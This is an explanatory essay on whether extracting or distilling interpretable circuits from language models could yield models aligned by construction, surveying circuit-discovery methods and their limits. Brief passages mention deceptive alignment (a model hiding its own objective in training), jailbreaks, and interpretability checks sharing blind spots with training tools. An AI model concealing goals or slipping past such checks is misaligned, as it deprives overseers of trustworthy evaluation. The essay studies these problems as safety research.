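# Whether distilling identified circuits can produce models that are aligned by construction

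## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, and distillation is a technique for making a small network from a large one. Researchers might combine them to build AI systems that behave as people intend. They would find the part of a large model that does a desired task, build a small model from that part alone, and deploy the small model. The small model would leave out whatever else the large model had acquired in training. People could then trust it because of what it contains, with tests as secondary evidence.

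*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), from the AI company OpenAI, describes a case small enough to follow from end to end. Researchers trained language models with most of their connections forced to zero, then cut each model down to the smallest piece that could still do a given task. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The surviving piece has two neurons in the earliest layer and one attention operation in layer 10, linked by five channels. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and the other separates single from double. At the end of the string, the attention operation finds the opening mark and copies its type forward. This piece still closed strings correctly when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the piece's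 few connections.

Someone could ship that piece as a product. It would close quotation marks and have no machinery for anything else, good or bad. Nobody needs such a product, so the proposal's value depends on whether the same steps work for a job like answering medical questions honestly, in a model with billions of connections, none of which was forced to be zero.

### What researchers find inside a model

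An AI system is aligned when its goals and behaviour are consistent with what people value and intend. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, lists the main ways in which language models fall short. They produce plausible falsehoods and harmful content, and their good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. A model might also behave well in training while concealing an objective of its own, which researchers call deceptive alignment. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards the answers human raters prefer. Naseem argues that this improves surface behaviour but gives little insight into whether the model has adopted the intended values or merely imitates them. Researchers have reason to examine a model's internals because two models could give raters the same answers even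 if only one had adopted those values.

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds something back to it. Layers have two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between tokens, according to the formula

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

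Each token has a query (a row of $Q$), a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$), and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The head scores a token's query against the keys of the tokens before it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes one token at a time through a large set of neurons, and seems to store much of what the model has learned about the world.

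The numbers that pass through these components are activations. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a concept, such as "this text is French". Most features do not match up one-to-one with neurons, which makes a network harder to read. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. For example, the joint activations of two neurons form a plane, which has room for three directions 120 degrees apart. Each direction has an overlap of −0.5 (the cosine of 120 degrees) with each of the others, so switching one feature on disturbs the readings of the other two. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Superposition makes a network hard to cut apart, because each neuron takes part in several unrelated computations and removing neurons does not cleanly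 remove just one of them.

A circuit, such as the quote closer, is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. Researchers look for circuits chiefly by interfering with the network. In ablation, they switch a component off, usually by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs, and measure how much worse the model does. In activation patching, they insert an activation from one run into another. For instance, they might run a model on a string that opens with a single quotation mark, record one attention head's output, and paste it into a run on a string that opens with a double mark. If the model now closes the double-quoted string with a single mark, the head was carrying the information about quote type.

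Researchers can test a candidate circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring the fraction of the behaviour that remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. If the full model gets 90% of cases right and the circuit alone gets 81% right, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

### Output distillation

Distillation began as a way to reduce the computation needed to run models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small "student" model on the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to every possible answer. A teacher that labels a picture "BMW" also gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". These probabilities carry information about how the teacher generalises that the label alone lacks.

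The last layer of a classifier gives every option $i$ a score $z_i$, its logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. At that temperature, three options with logits 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (which sum to slightly more than 1 because of rounding). At temperature 2, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is unchanged, but the least likely option is now more than five times as probable, so a student trained to match these probabilities gets a much stronger signal about the options the teacher ranked low.

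The student computes its own probabilities $q_i$ at the same temperature, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets:

$$L = T^2 \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the student's logits for the same input are 3, 2 and 1. At temperature 2 its probabilities are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, the sum is about 0.06, and multiplying by $T^2 = 4$ gives a loss of about 0.24. The loss reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Hinton and colleagues wrote it as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so training pushes the student in the same direction either way. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, shrinking in proportion to $1/T^2$ as the temperature rises. Without it, changing the temperature would change the balance between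 this loss and a second one that Hinton and colleagues added for the correct labels, which they generally weighted much lower.

The technique worked well from the start. On the MNIST test set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller network with ordinary training made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues also tried removing every example of the digit 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. This is a good result for compression, but it is also an early reason for caution about expecting a student to receive only what its training examples display.

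The loss does not measure how either model arrives at its probabilities. Hinton and colleagues intended this, since they proposed thinking of a network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular set of weights. A student may therefore reach a loss of zero while computing its outputs differently from its teacher. *Distilled Circuits* compared the language model GPT-2 with its distilled version DistilGPT2, along with several other pairs, and found that students can reorganise, compress and discard the teacher's components. Output distillation alone gives no reason to conclude that the student has kept a given mechanism. The proposal needs a stricter procedure, either circuit distillation, which adds a term to the loss so that chosen components of the student behave like the teacher's circuit, or circuit extraction, which deletes everything outside the circuit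 and runs what is left.

### What "by construction" could mean

Programmers used the phrase "by construction" first. *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (Runge, Bordis and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the programmer writes the specification before the program. The specification is a triple, $\{P\}\,S\,\{Q\}$, which means that if condition $P$ holds and the statement $S$ runs, then $S$ finishes and condition $Q$ holds afterwards. $S$ starts as a placeholder, which the programmer fills by applying rules from a small fixed set. Each rule replaces a placeholder with something more concrete and has a side condition for the programmer to check. When no placeholders remain, the program meets its specification.

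One of their examples finds the largest number in a list. $P$ requires the list to have at least one element. $Q$ requires the result to be in the list and no element to exceed it. The programmer splits the task into a start, a loop and a return statement, and writes down what must be true between them. For the loop, the programmer also states that on every pass the current candidate must be the largest of the elements examined so far. Each pass examines one more element, so the loop eventually ends with the whole list examined. The programmer then knows that the answer is right for every non-empty list, including those that are never tested.

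Runge and colleagues contrast this with post-hoc verification, in which programmers write the code first and prove it correct later. Both approaches end in a proof, but AI developers currently have neither. In its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the interpretability company Goodfire calls current practice "guess-and-check": developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the training setup and start again, hoping that the evaluations catch everything that matters. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, similarly says that developers can learn of a model's jailbreaks (tricks that get it to give up forbidden information) only by finding them.

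If a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same source. It doesn't limit how often the model fails when someone searches for prompts that cause failures, or when the model behaves differently once it is in use.

"Aligned by construction" could claim either of two things about a model. In the strong sense it is a guarantee over all inputs. Write $M$ for the model, $X$ for every input it could receive, and $\varphi(x,y)$ for the statement that $y$ is an acceptable response to $x$. The strong claim is then

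$$\forall x \in X:\ \varphi(x, M(x))$$

and it must follow from how people built $M$. In the weak sense, knowledge of the construction gives better grounds for trust than testing alone:

$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{tests, construction}) > P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{tests})$$

The program that finds the largest number meets the strong standard. No one can write down $\varphi$ for a language model in open conversation, so the strong claim is out of reach for language models regardless of the engineering, except perhaps on narrow tasks. The weak claim is nearly too easy to meet, because almost any knowledge of a model's internals should raise confidence a little. It becomes interesting only when the gain in confidence is large and checks that take less work would not have provided it.

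There are some theoretical guarantees for distillation. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) examines when a trained model can be distilled efficiently into a graph neural network, a type of network that sends messages along the links of a graph. ("Alignment" in the title means the fit between a network's structure and an algorithm.) The paper considers graph algorithms such as Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths by repeating one local update, and assumes that the source model represents the algorithm's simple subroutines as linear directions. Its framework is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a guarantee means a high probability of a low error rate on inputs of a given kind. This is weaker than a guarantee that holds for all $x$, even though there is an exact algorithm to copy.

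"Aligned by construction" is easy to confuse with "interpretable by construction". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace a long line of work on models designed to be readable by people, including decision trees and linear models. Distillation has already been used to train such models. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes students made of logic operations, which stay readable while gaining accuracy from a conventional neural teacher used only during training. That paper's claim concerns interpretability and accuracy, and a readable model can still be a bad one. For example, a bank could deploy a decision tree that discriminates against applicants by postcode, even though anyone who read the tree could see the rule.

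### Six conditions

Written out as an argument, alignment by construction needs six things to be true.

1. Someone can specify the wanted behaviour. For the largest number in a list, a line of logic is enough. Honesty has no such line, and neither does refusing dangerous requests while granting harmless ones that resemble them. Naseem adds that human values differ between communities and often conflict, so a perfect method of construction would still leave open whose specification to build. A partial specification might do for some purposes. Goodfire points to a wide territory between accepting any algorithm that gives the right outputs and writing the program by hand.

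2. Researchers can locate a circuit for that behaviour. It may not have one in any useful sense. In *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, a dialogue on the Alignment Forum (a website for technical work on AI safety), Charbel Raphael argues that deception could be so diffuse that no part of a model is deceptive. If that is possible for deception, it is possible for honesty too, and then there is nothing to cut out.

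3. The circuit is complete, meaning that it includes whatever contributes to the behaviour on any input. Researchers find circuits with a chosen set of prompts. A component that matters only on prompts outside the set leaves no trace in the results, and they will leave it out. A quote-closing circuit that someone found with short, simple strings could lack the part that deals with one quotation mark nested inside another.

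4. The student runs the same computation as the circuit. Extraction comes close to satisfying this automatically, since the weights are the teacher's own, although the circuit now has to work without the signals that the deleted components used to send it. A student that learns by training has weights of its own, and sameness becomes an empirical matter.

5. The student contains nothing else that could produce unwanted behaviour. Starting points matter a great deal here. A student that begins as a ready-made language model brings along everything that model had already absorbed, and copying a good circuit into it removes none of that. Superposition complicates even a clean extraction, because the neurons in the circuit also hold fragments of other computations.

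6. Safe parts stay safe when someone combines them. Programmers have a rule for this. Two statements $S_1$ and $S_2$, run in sequence, take $P$ to $Q$ provided that some intermediate condition $R$ exists for which both $\{P\}\,S_1\,\{R\}$ and $\{R\}\,S_2\,\{Q\}$ hold. Transformer components come with no such contracts, and all of them write into the same residual stream. Imagine a circuit that refuses dangerous requests in plain English and another that decodes scrambled text. Each is harmless alone. If the decoding happens in a later layer than the refusal check, a scrambled request gets through.

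The strong sense requires all six. Completeness and the absence of anything else also conflict. Researchers who want a circuit to cover rare inputs have to add components, and each one may bring unwanted computations with it. If they trim the circuit to remove those computations, it stops covering some cases. A narrow task such as closing quotation marks allows a workable compromise, but a general assistant may not, since a circuit for "respond helpfully to anything" could turn out to be most of the model, and extracting it would change little.

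The weak sense requires less, and there is a reasonable argument for it. If researchers misunderstand a model and only audit it, any hidden behaviour stays in the model despite a reassuring report. If they instead build a new model from their understanding, a missing piece tends to reduce performance, which ordinary tests detect easily, so some safety errors become competence errors. This argument applies to things the researchers left out, but not to parts they included whose function they had misjudged, or to cases where the student model found its own way back to full performance.

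### How much anyone has claimed

Published work close to the proposal claims much less than alignment. The closest in method is *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025), which trains a student to copy the internal behaviour of a known circuit as well as the teacher's answers. Wadhwa and colleagues present this as an efficient and more interpretable way to transfer a specific capability. They write that it applies only where researchers have access to the teacher's internals, already know a plausible circuit, and have a student that shows a weak version of the capability. They recommend ordinary distillation for anyone who wants a generally capable small model, and they regard transferring very broad capabilities, whose circuit may span most of the model, as contrary to their aim. They use the word "alignment" often, always to mean matching student components to teacher components,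 so readers from AI safety can easily read more into the abstract than was intended.

Sparse models are inefficient to train and run, and one of OpenAI's two proposed remedies is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. OpenAI warns that its findings are "no guarantee" that the approach will extend to more capable systems, and that much of the computation remains unexplained even in its small sparse models. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers' own post about the work, gives the long-term goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The researchers want such a model mainly to help develop a general theory of cognition. A model that people understood completely would largely meet the conditions on location and completeness, but it would not make specification any easier.

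The most ambitious claims come from Goodfire, which calls its programme intentional design. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Don’t Fight Backprop* (March 2026) introduces it as a new pillar of the company's research. Goodfire proposes to influence what a model learns from each example during training. In its essay, the company compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, which runs without correction until it finishes, and says that interpretability could close the loop.

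The illustration in the essay is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate everywhere. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For feature $i$ with direction $d_i$, the company computes, in effect,

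$$a_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} f_i(t)\,\langle d_i, g_t\rangle$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens, $f_i(t)$ is how active the feature is at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient in the residual stream there. The value $a_i$ estimates how much this text would push feature $i$. With a readable label on each feature, a person could keep the changes to arithmetic and reject the pirate talk. For alignment, Goodfire imagines a language model with a written constitution doing the choosing, example by example.

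Goodfire reports that removing the pirate direction from the gradient, the obvious way to reject the change, fails. The data still reward pirate talk, so the model learns to produce it another way. The company therefore tries to avoid fighting gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Its main example concerns hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model so that training cannot alter the activations it reads. According to the company, the method reduced hallucinations and held up over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. Goodfire is reporting on its own product area, however, and hallucinations are something a probe could already detect reasonably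 well.

Goodfire's intentional design keeps the large model whole and tries to stop it from acquiring unwanted traits, whereas the proposal would distil a circuit and leave those traits behind. Goodfire says it does not intend to write networks by hand. It says its current techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours: learning selectively, unlearning, speeding up generalisation and rewiring small circuits. Broad traits such as verbosity or caution are relatively easy to shape. Specifying complex computations and reliably producing them through training is a long-term goal. Designing circuits would first require understanding them, which Goodfire says the field is only beginning to succeed at. The meaning of a model's components also drifts during training, so labels that were right at the start may be wrong later.

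Amodei and others want interpretability to serve as an independent check on finished models, but a tool that has already shaped a model is no longer independent of it. Goodfire discusses this objection to using interpretability in training at length, and suggests using faster tools during training and keeping slower, more powerful ones for the final examination. It concedes that the most successful current tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so both sets could have the same blind spot, and that all the proposed solutions are still hypothetical. The objection applies equally to circuit distillation, where the problem arises at the first step, when the circuit is identified. If ablation and patching were used to identify the circuit, they will tend to miss the same things when they are used again to check the student.

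## Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Circuit discovery starts with a task narrow enough to score automatically. The best-studied example is indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Researchers have tested new discovery methods on the same task ever since.

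### From a task to a circuit

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

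They also needed contrast inputs, which resemble the original prompts but lack the information the task depends on. They kept the templates but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name repeats, so no name is the clear answer. These prompts supply the replacement activations for patching.

Ablating a head by setting its output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over contrast prompts from the same template, which removes information about the names but keeps information about the grammar.

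They then worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a head sends to one chosen destination and leaves its other connections alone. Patching into the final logits identified three "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Patching into the name movers' queries, which determine where they attend, identified four "S-inhibition" heads (the S is for "subject") that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Those four depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Together the heads carry out a short algorithm: find the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues also found "negative name movers", which make the right answer less likely. They speculated that these heads help the model hedge.

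The 26 heads aren't a model on their own. Wang and colleagues kept the MLP layers running while they studied the heads, and when they removed every MLP layer after the first, GPT-2 Small could no longer do the task.

### Automating the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps shared by several earlier studies of this type. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric. They then decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads and layers or into single neurons. Finally, they patch repeatedly, removing whatever proves unimportant. The paper's ACDC algorithm automates the patching.

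ACDC treats the model as a graph $G$, whose edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. It keeps a working copy $H$, which starts as the whole graph, and moves from the output back towards the input. At each component it tries removing the incoming edges one at a time. To remove an edge, it replaces the signal on that edge with the one from the contrast prompt. The removal becomes permanent if

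$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the reduced model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. With $\tau = 0.01$, ACDC discards an edge whose removal raises the divergence from 0.200 to 0.205 and keeps one whose removal raises it to 0.230. The rule limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so many small losses can add up.

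GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail. In the Greater-Than task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges for this task, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It did less well on the task of identifying indirect objects. It missed the negative name movers when it used logit difference as its metric, because removing them improves the score, and it recovered them only at very small thresholds when it used KL divergence. This bias could do serious harm in a safety application, because a component that suppresses a behaviour may be the one most worth keeping.

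ACDC has to run the model separately for every edge it tests, which becomes expensive in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together from a gradient. Let $a_c(x)$ be component $c$'s activation on the original prompt and $a_c(x')$ its activation on the contrast prompt. The estimated effect of patching on a metric $L$ is

$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

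Suppose the activation is a single number that would change from 2 to 5, and $L$ falls by 0.1 for every unit of increase. The estimate is then 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3. It assumes that $L$ keeps changing at the same rate, so it fails where the gradient is close to zero at the original prompt and steep a little further on. A refinement, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two prompts:

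$$\hat e_c^{\,IG} = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the two prompts, the numbers that represent their tokens at the model's input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses five points. It also uses relevance patching (RelP), which also multiplies the activation difference by the gradient, but treats some parts of the model, such as its attention patterns, as constants when computing the gradient.

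A third approach learns which components to keep. Each component $i$ gets an adjustable number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its original activation with its contrast activation:

$$\tilde a_i = m_i\,a_i(x) + (1 - m_i)\,a_i(x')$$

Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only this mask. In simplified form, it minimises

$$D_{KL}(M\,\|\,M_m) + \lambda\sum_i m_i$$

where $M$ is the full model, $M_m$ is the masked model and $\lambda$ is a price on every component kept. At the end, each $m_i$ rounds to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an existing method of this type, Subnetwork Probing, and found it competitive with ACDC. They also ran the methods on networks whose trained weights they had reset. The learned masks made some progress even there, which suggests that a flexible enough search can find circuits that don't exist.

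### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit once someone has found it. Write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when only circuit $C$ is running and everything else is ablated, and $F(M)$ for the full model's average. The first criterion is faithfulness, which requires

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

to be small. Their circuit differed from the model by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the original 3.56. Many later papers use a normalised version,

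$$\frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is the score with every candidate component ablated. This version gives the circuit no credit for performance that would have remained anyway.

A faithful circuit can still omit half of the mechanism. Imagine a model with two identical routes to the answer, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that succeeds if either one works. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful. The second criterion, completeness, detects the omission by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

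$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $K$ is the whole of $C_1$, the circuit has nothing left while the model still succeeds through $C_2$, so the difference is large.

Minimality, the third criterion, requires every component $v$ in the circuit to matter in some situation. For each $v$ there must be a set $K$ of other circuit components such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

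is large. The set $K$ is necessary because of redundancy. In the model with two routes, removing part of $C_1$ changes nothing until someone has also removed $C_2$.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, although some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. The completeness results were mixed. Wang and colleagues couldn't try every subset, so they first removed random sets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit tracked the model closely. They then built up sets one head at a time, always choosing the head that widened the gap between the circuit and the model. This search found sets with a gap as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads of several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

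### Backup components

Wang and colleagues had noticed the redundancy earlier, when they ablated all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, which normally do little of this work, had started to copy the name instead. The circuit includes eight of these "backup name movers". Wang and colleagues guessed that they result from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so the network learns to work without them.

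Backup heads distort the results of any method that scores components separately. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched each group of heads and measured how much performance fell. The backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14, which would rank the backups above the heads that normally do the job. They then repeated the measurement while holding selected downstream components at their original values, so that those components couldn't compensate. The name movers now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

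*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. Backup paths usually meet at an OR gate, where either input is enough. Corrupting one input of an OR gate therefore has no effect, but restoring one input in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. At an AND gate the results are reversed. Patching in only one direction will miss one type of gate, so the paper proposes combining both directions. Testing every combination of components would also find the OR gates, but there are too many combinations for this to be practical.

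Vaidyanathan and colleagues handle combinations of attention heads by learning which sets are worth testing. Their method, JuntaLearner, starts with large sets, which are likely to contain both a component and its backup, and gradually shrinks them. On five tasks in models of up to 8 billion parameters, removing the heads it found hurt performance more than removing the heads that gradient-based methods chose. But JuntaLearner considers only attention heads, so it would miss a backup in an MLP layer.

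Some circuits seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent whether something is alive. It removed a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 from each model, and a second search with EAP-IG then found almost nothing in any of them. The paper notes that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many more edges or appeared only with other data. The result is good evidence against a second compact circuit, but the proposal would also need evidence against a diffuse one.

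### The choice of ablation

Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the signals that the circuit receives, so a high faithfulness score may partly reflect how well the circuit tolerates unusual inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by swapping some parts of known circuits for others to produce many candidates of equal size. They compared each candidate's faithfulness score with its performance on new prompts. They measured performance on Greater-Than by how often the candidate gave a later year, and on the other tasks by how often its answers matched the full model's. A "misranking" is a pair of candidates in which the one with the higher faithfulness score performed worse.

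On Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of circuits when the replacement signals came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. In the zero-ablation misrankings, the circuit ranked higher by faithfulness gave a later year 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit. Zeros are not always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published indirect-object circuit with altered versions, faithfulness misranked 33.9% of pairs under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had earlier tried to recover the circuits of two tiny hand-compiled transformers. They did badly when patching with contrast activations but recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros.

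The figures for zero and mean ablation probably overstate the problem, because Geng and colleagues always measured performance using signals from other prompts, and scores from a different ablation method will tend to differ from that measure. But misranking also occurred when the score and the performance measure used the same kind of replacement, at a rate between 13.2% and 24.4% among circuits that four automated methods had found.

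Evaluators also differ in which connections they keep. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of a chosen component, including ones the discovery method never identified, which can make a circuit look better than it is. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) responds to such problems by assessing a circuit in six ways, including its stability when researchers rerun discovery on resampled data. For someone who plans to extract a circuit, the relevant test is the one that most resembles deployment, where average activations from a particular sentence template won't be available.

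### Consistency and specificity

A circuit that passes all these tests might still be a poor description of its task. Li and Subramani examined two further properties. A circuit is consistent if much the same parts appear for every example of the task, and specific if those parts matter more to that task than to others. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

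For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani scored every part of the model with EAP-IG and with RelP, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. "Reuse" is the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated circuits and tested accuracy on 200 other examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ from ablating task $B$'s circuit, and there are $n$ tasks, the specificity gap is

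$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit hurts it no more than ablating another task's circuit.

| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

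Circuits of whole heads and layers are consistent across examples of a task but barely specific to it, because different tasks share most of the same parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Circuits of neurons are specific, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model that Li and Subramani checked, so they offered no compromise between consistency and specificity. The indirect-object task was an exception to the neuron result. Ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, probably because the computation happens in attention heads, which a search over MLP neurons cannot select.

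The two scoring methods also located the circuits in largely different places. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of shared parts divided by the total number of distinct parts in the two circuits. At the level of heads and layers, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

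These findings held under both zero and mean ablation, but the study covers only fairly small models and short answers. Li and Subramani also suggest that sharing parts between tasks may be how models generalise, rather than a failure of circuit discovery. That would be reassuring for interpretability as a science, but it wouldn't help the proposal. Extracting a circuit of whole layers for addition also extracts components that the model uses for science questions. Extracting neurons avoids most of that, but they cover only a small part of what the model uses on a typical example.

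### Circuits in larger models

Most of these studies use models far smaller than the ones companies deploy. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) describes a method called hierarchical attribution graph decomposition for models of up to 70 billion parameters. The method first trains transcoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each layer's activations as a small number of active features. It then estimates how strongly each feature influences features in the next layer, and clusters related features into groups and those groups into larger ones. A graph neural network trained on circuits people have already identified selects promising groups, and the method searches only those. It uses ablation tests to find and remove features that make no difference.

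Uddin and colleagues measure success as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. On natural-language benchmarks their circuits kept between 74% and 88%, below the 90% they had set as the level at which a circuit counts as sufficient. Correct guesses also inflate the ratio. In WinoGrande, one of the benchmarks, the model must choose which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, so if the full model were right 70% of the time, random guessing would give a ratio of 71%. The reported ratio for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model on WinoGrande is 81%.

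The transcoders fail to reconstruct 15–20% of the variance in the activations, and nobody knows what computations the rest contains. The method also leaves out attention, although the indirect-object circuit consists entirely of attention heads. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and add that their validation is partly circular, because it relies on ablations that assume the circuit is complete. They leave confidence intervals across runs to future work and share their code only on request. Their results show that a search can finish on a model of this size, but are weak evidence that the search finds the mechanism.

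### What Certified Circuits certifies

One response to this instability is to keep only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on the exact choice of examples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee of this kind. Its procedure, which can use any discovery method, deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs discovery on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times with different random deletions. A component is "certified in" if discovery includes it with probability above a threshold $\tau$, and "certified out" if it excludes it with probability above $\tau$. The procedure abstains on the remaining components and leaves them out of the final circuit.

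The theorem states that every certified decision stays the same for any dataset that differs from the original by at most $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. The default settings for image models are $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$. They give log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so $r = 1$. With 99.9% confidence, then, changing any one example would not change whether a given certified component belongs to the circuit. Larger datasets allow larger values, up to 59 in the experiments.

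Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits are smaller. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit reached full accuracy with 12.9% of the model's edges, against 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 83% to 95%, above the full model's 78%. That gain is less impressive than it seems, because each class's circuit is tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always predicted its own class would score 100%.

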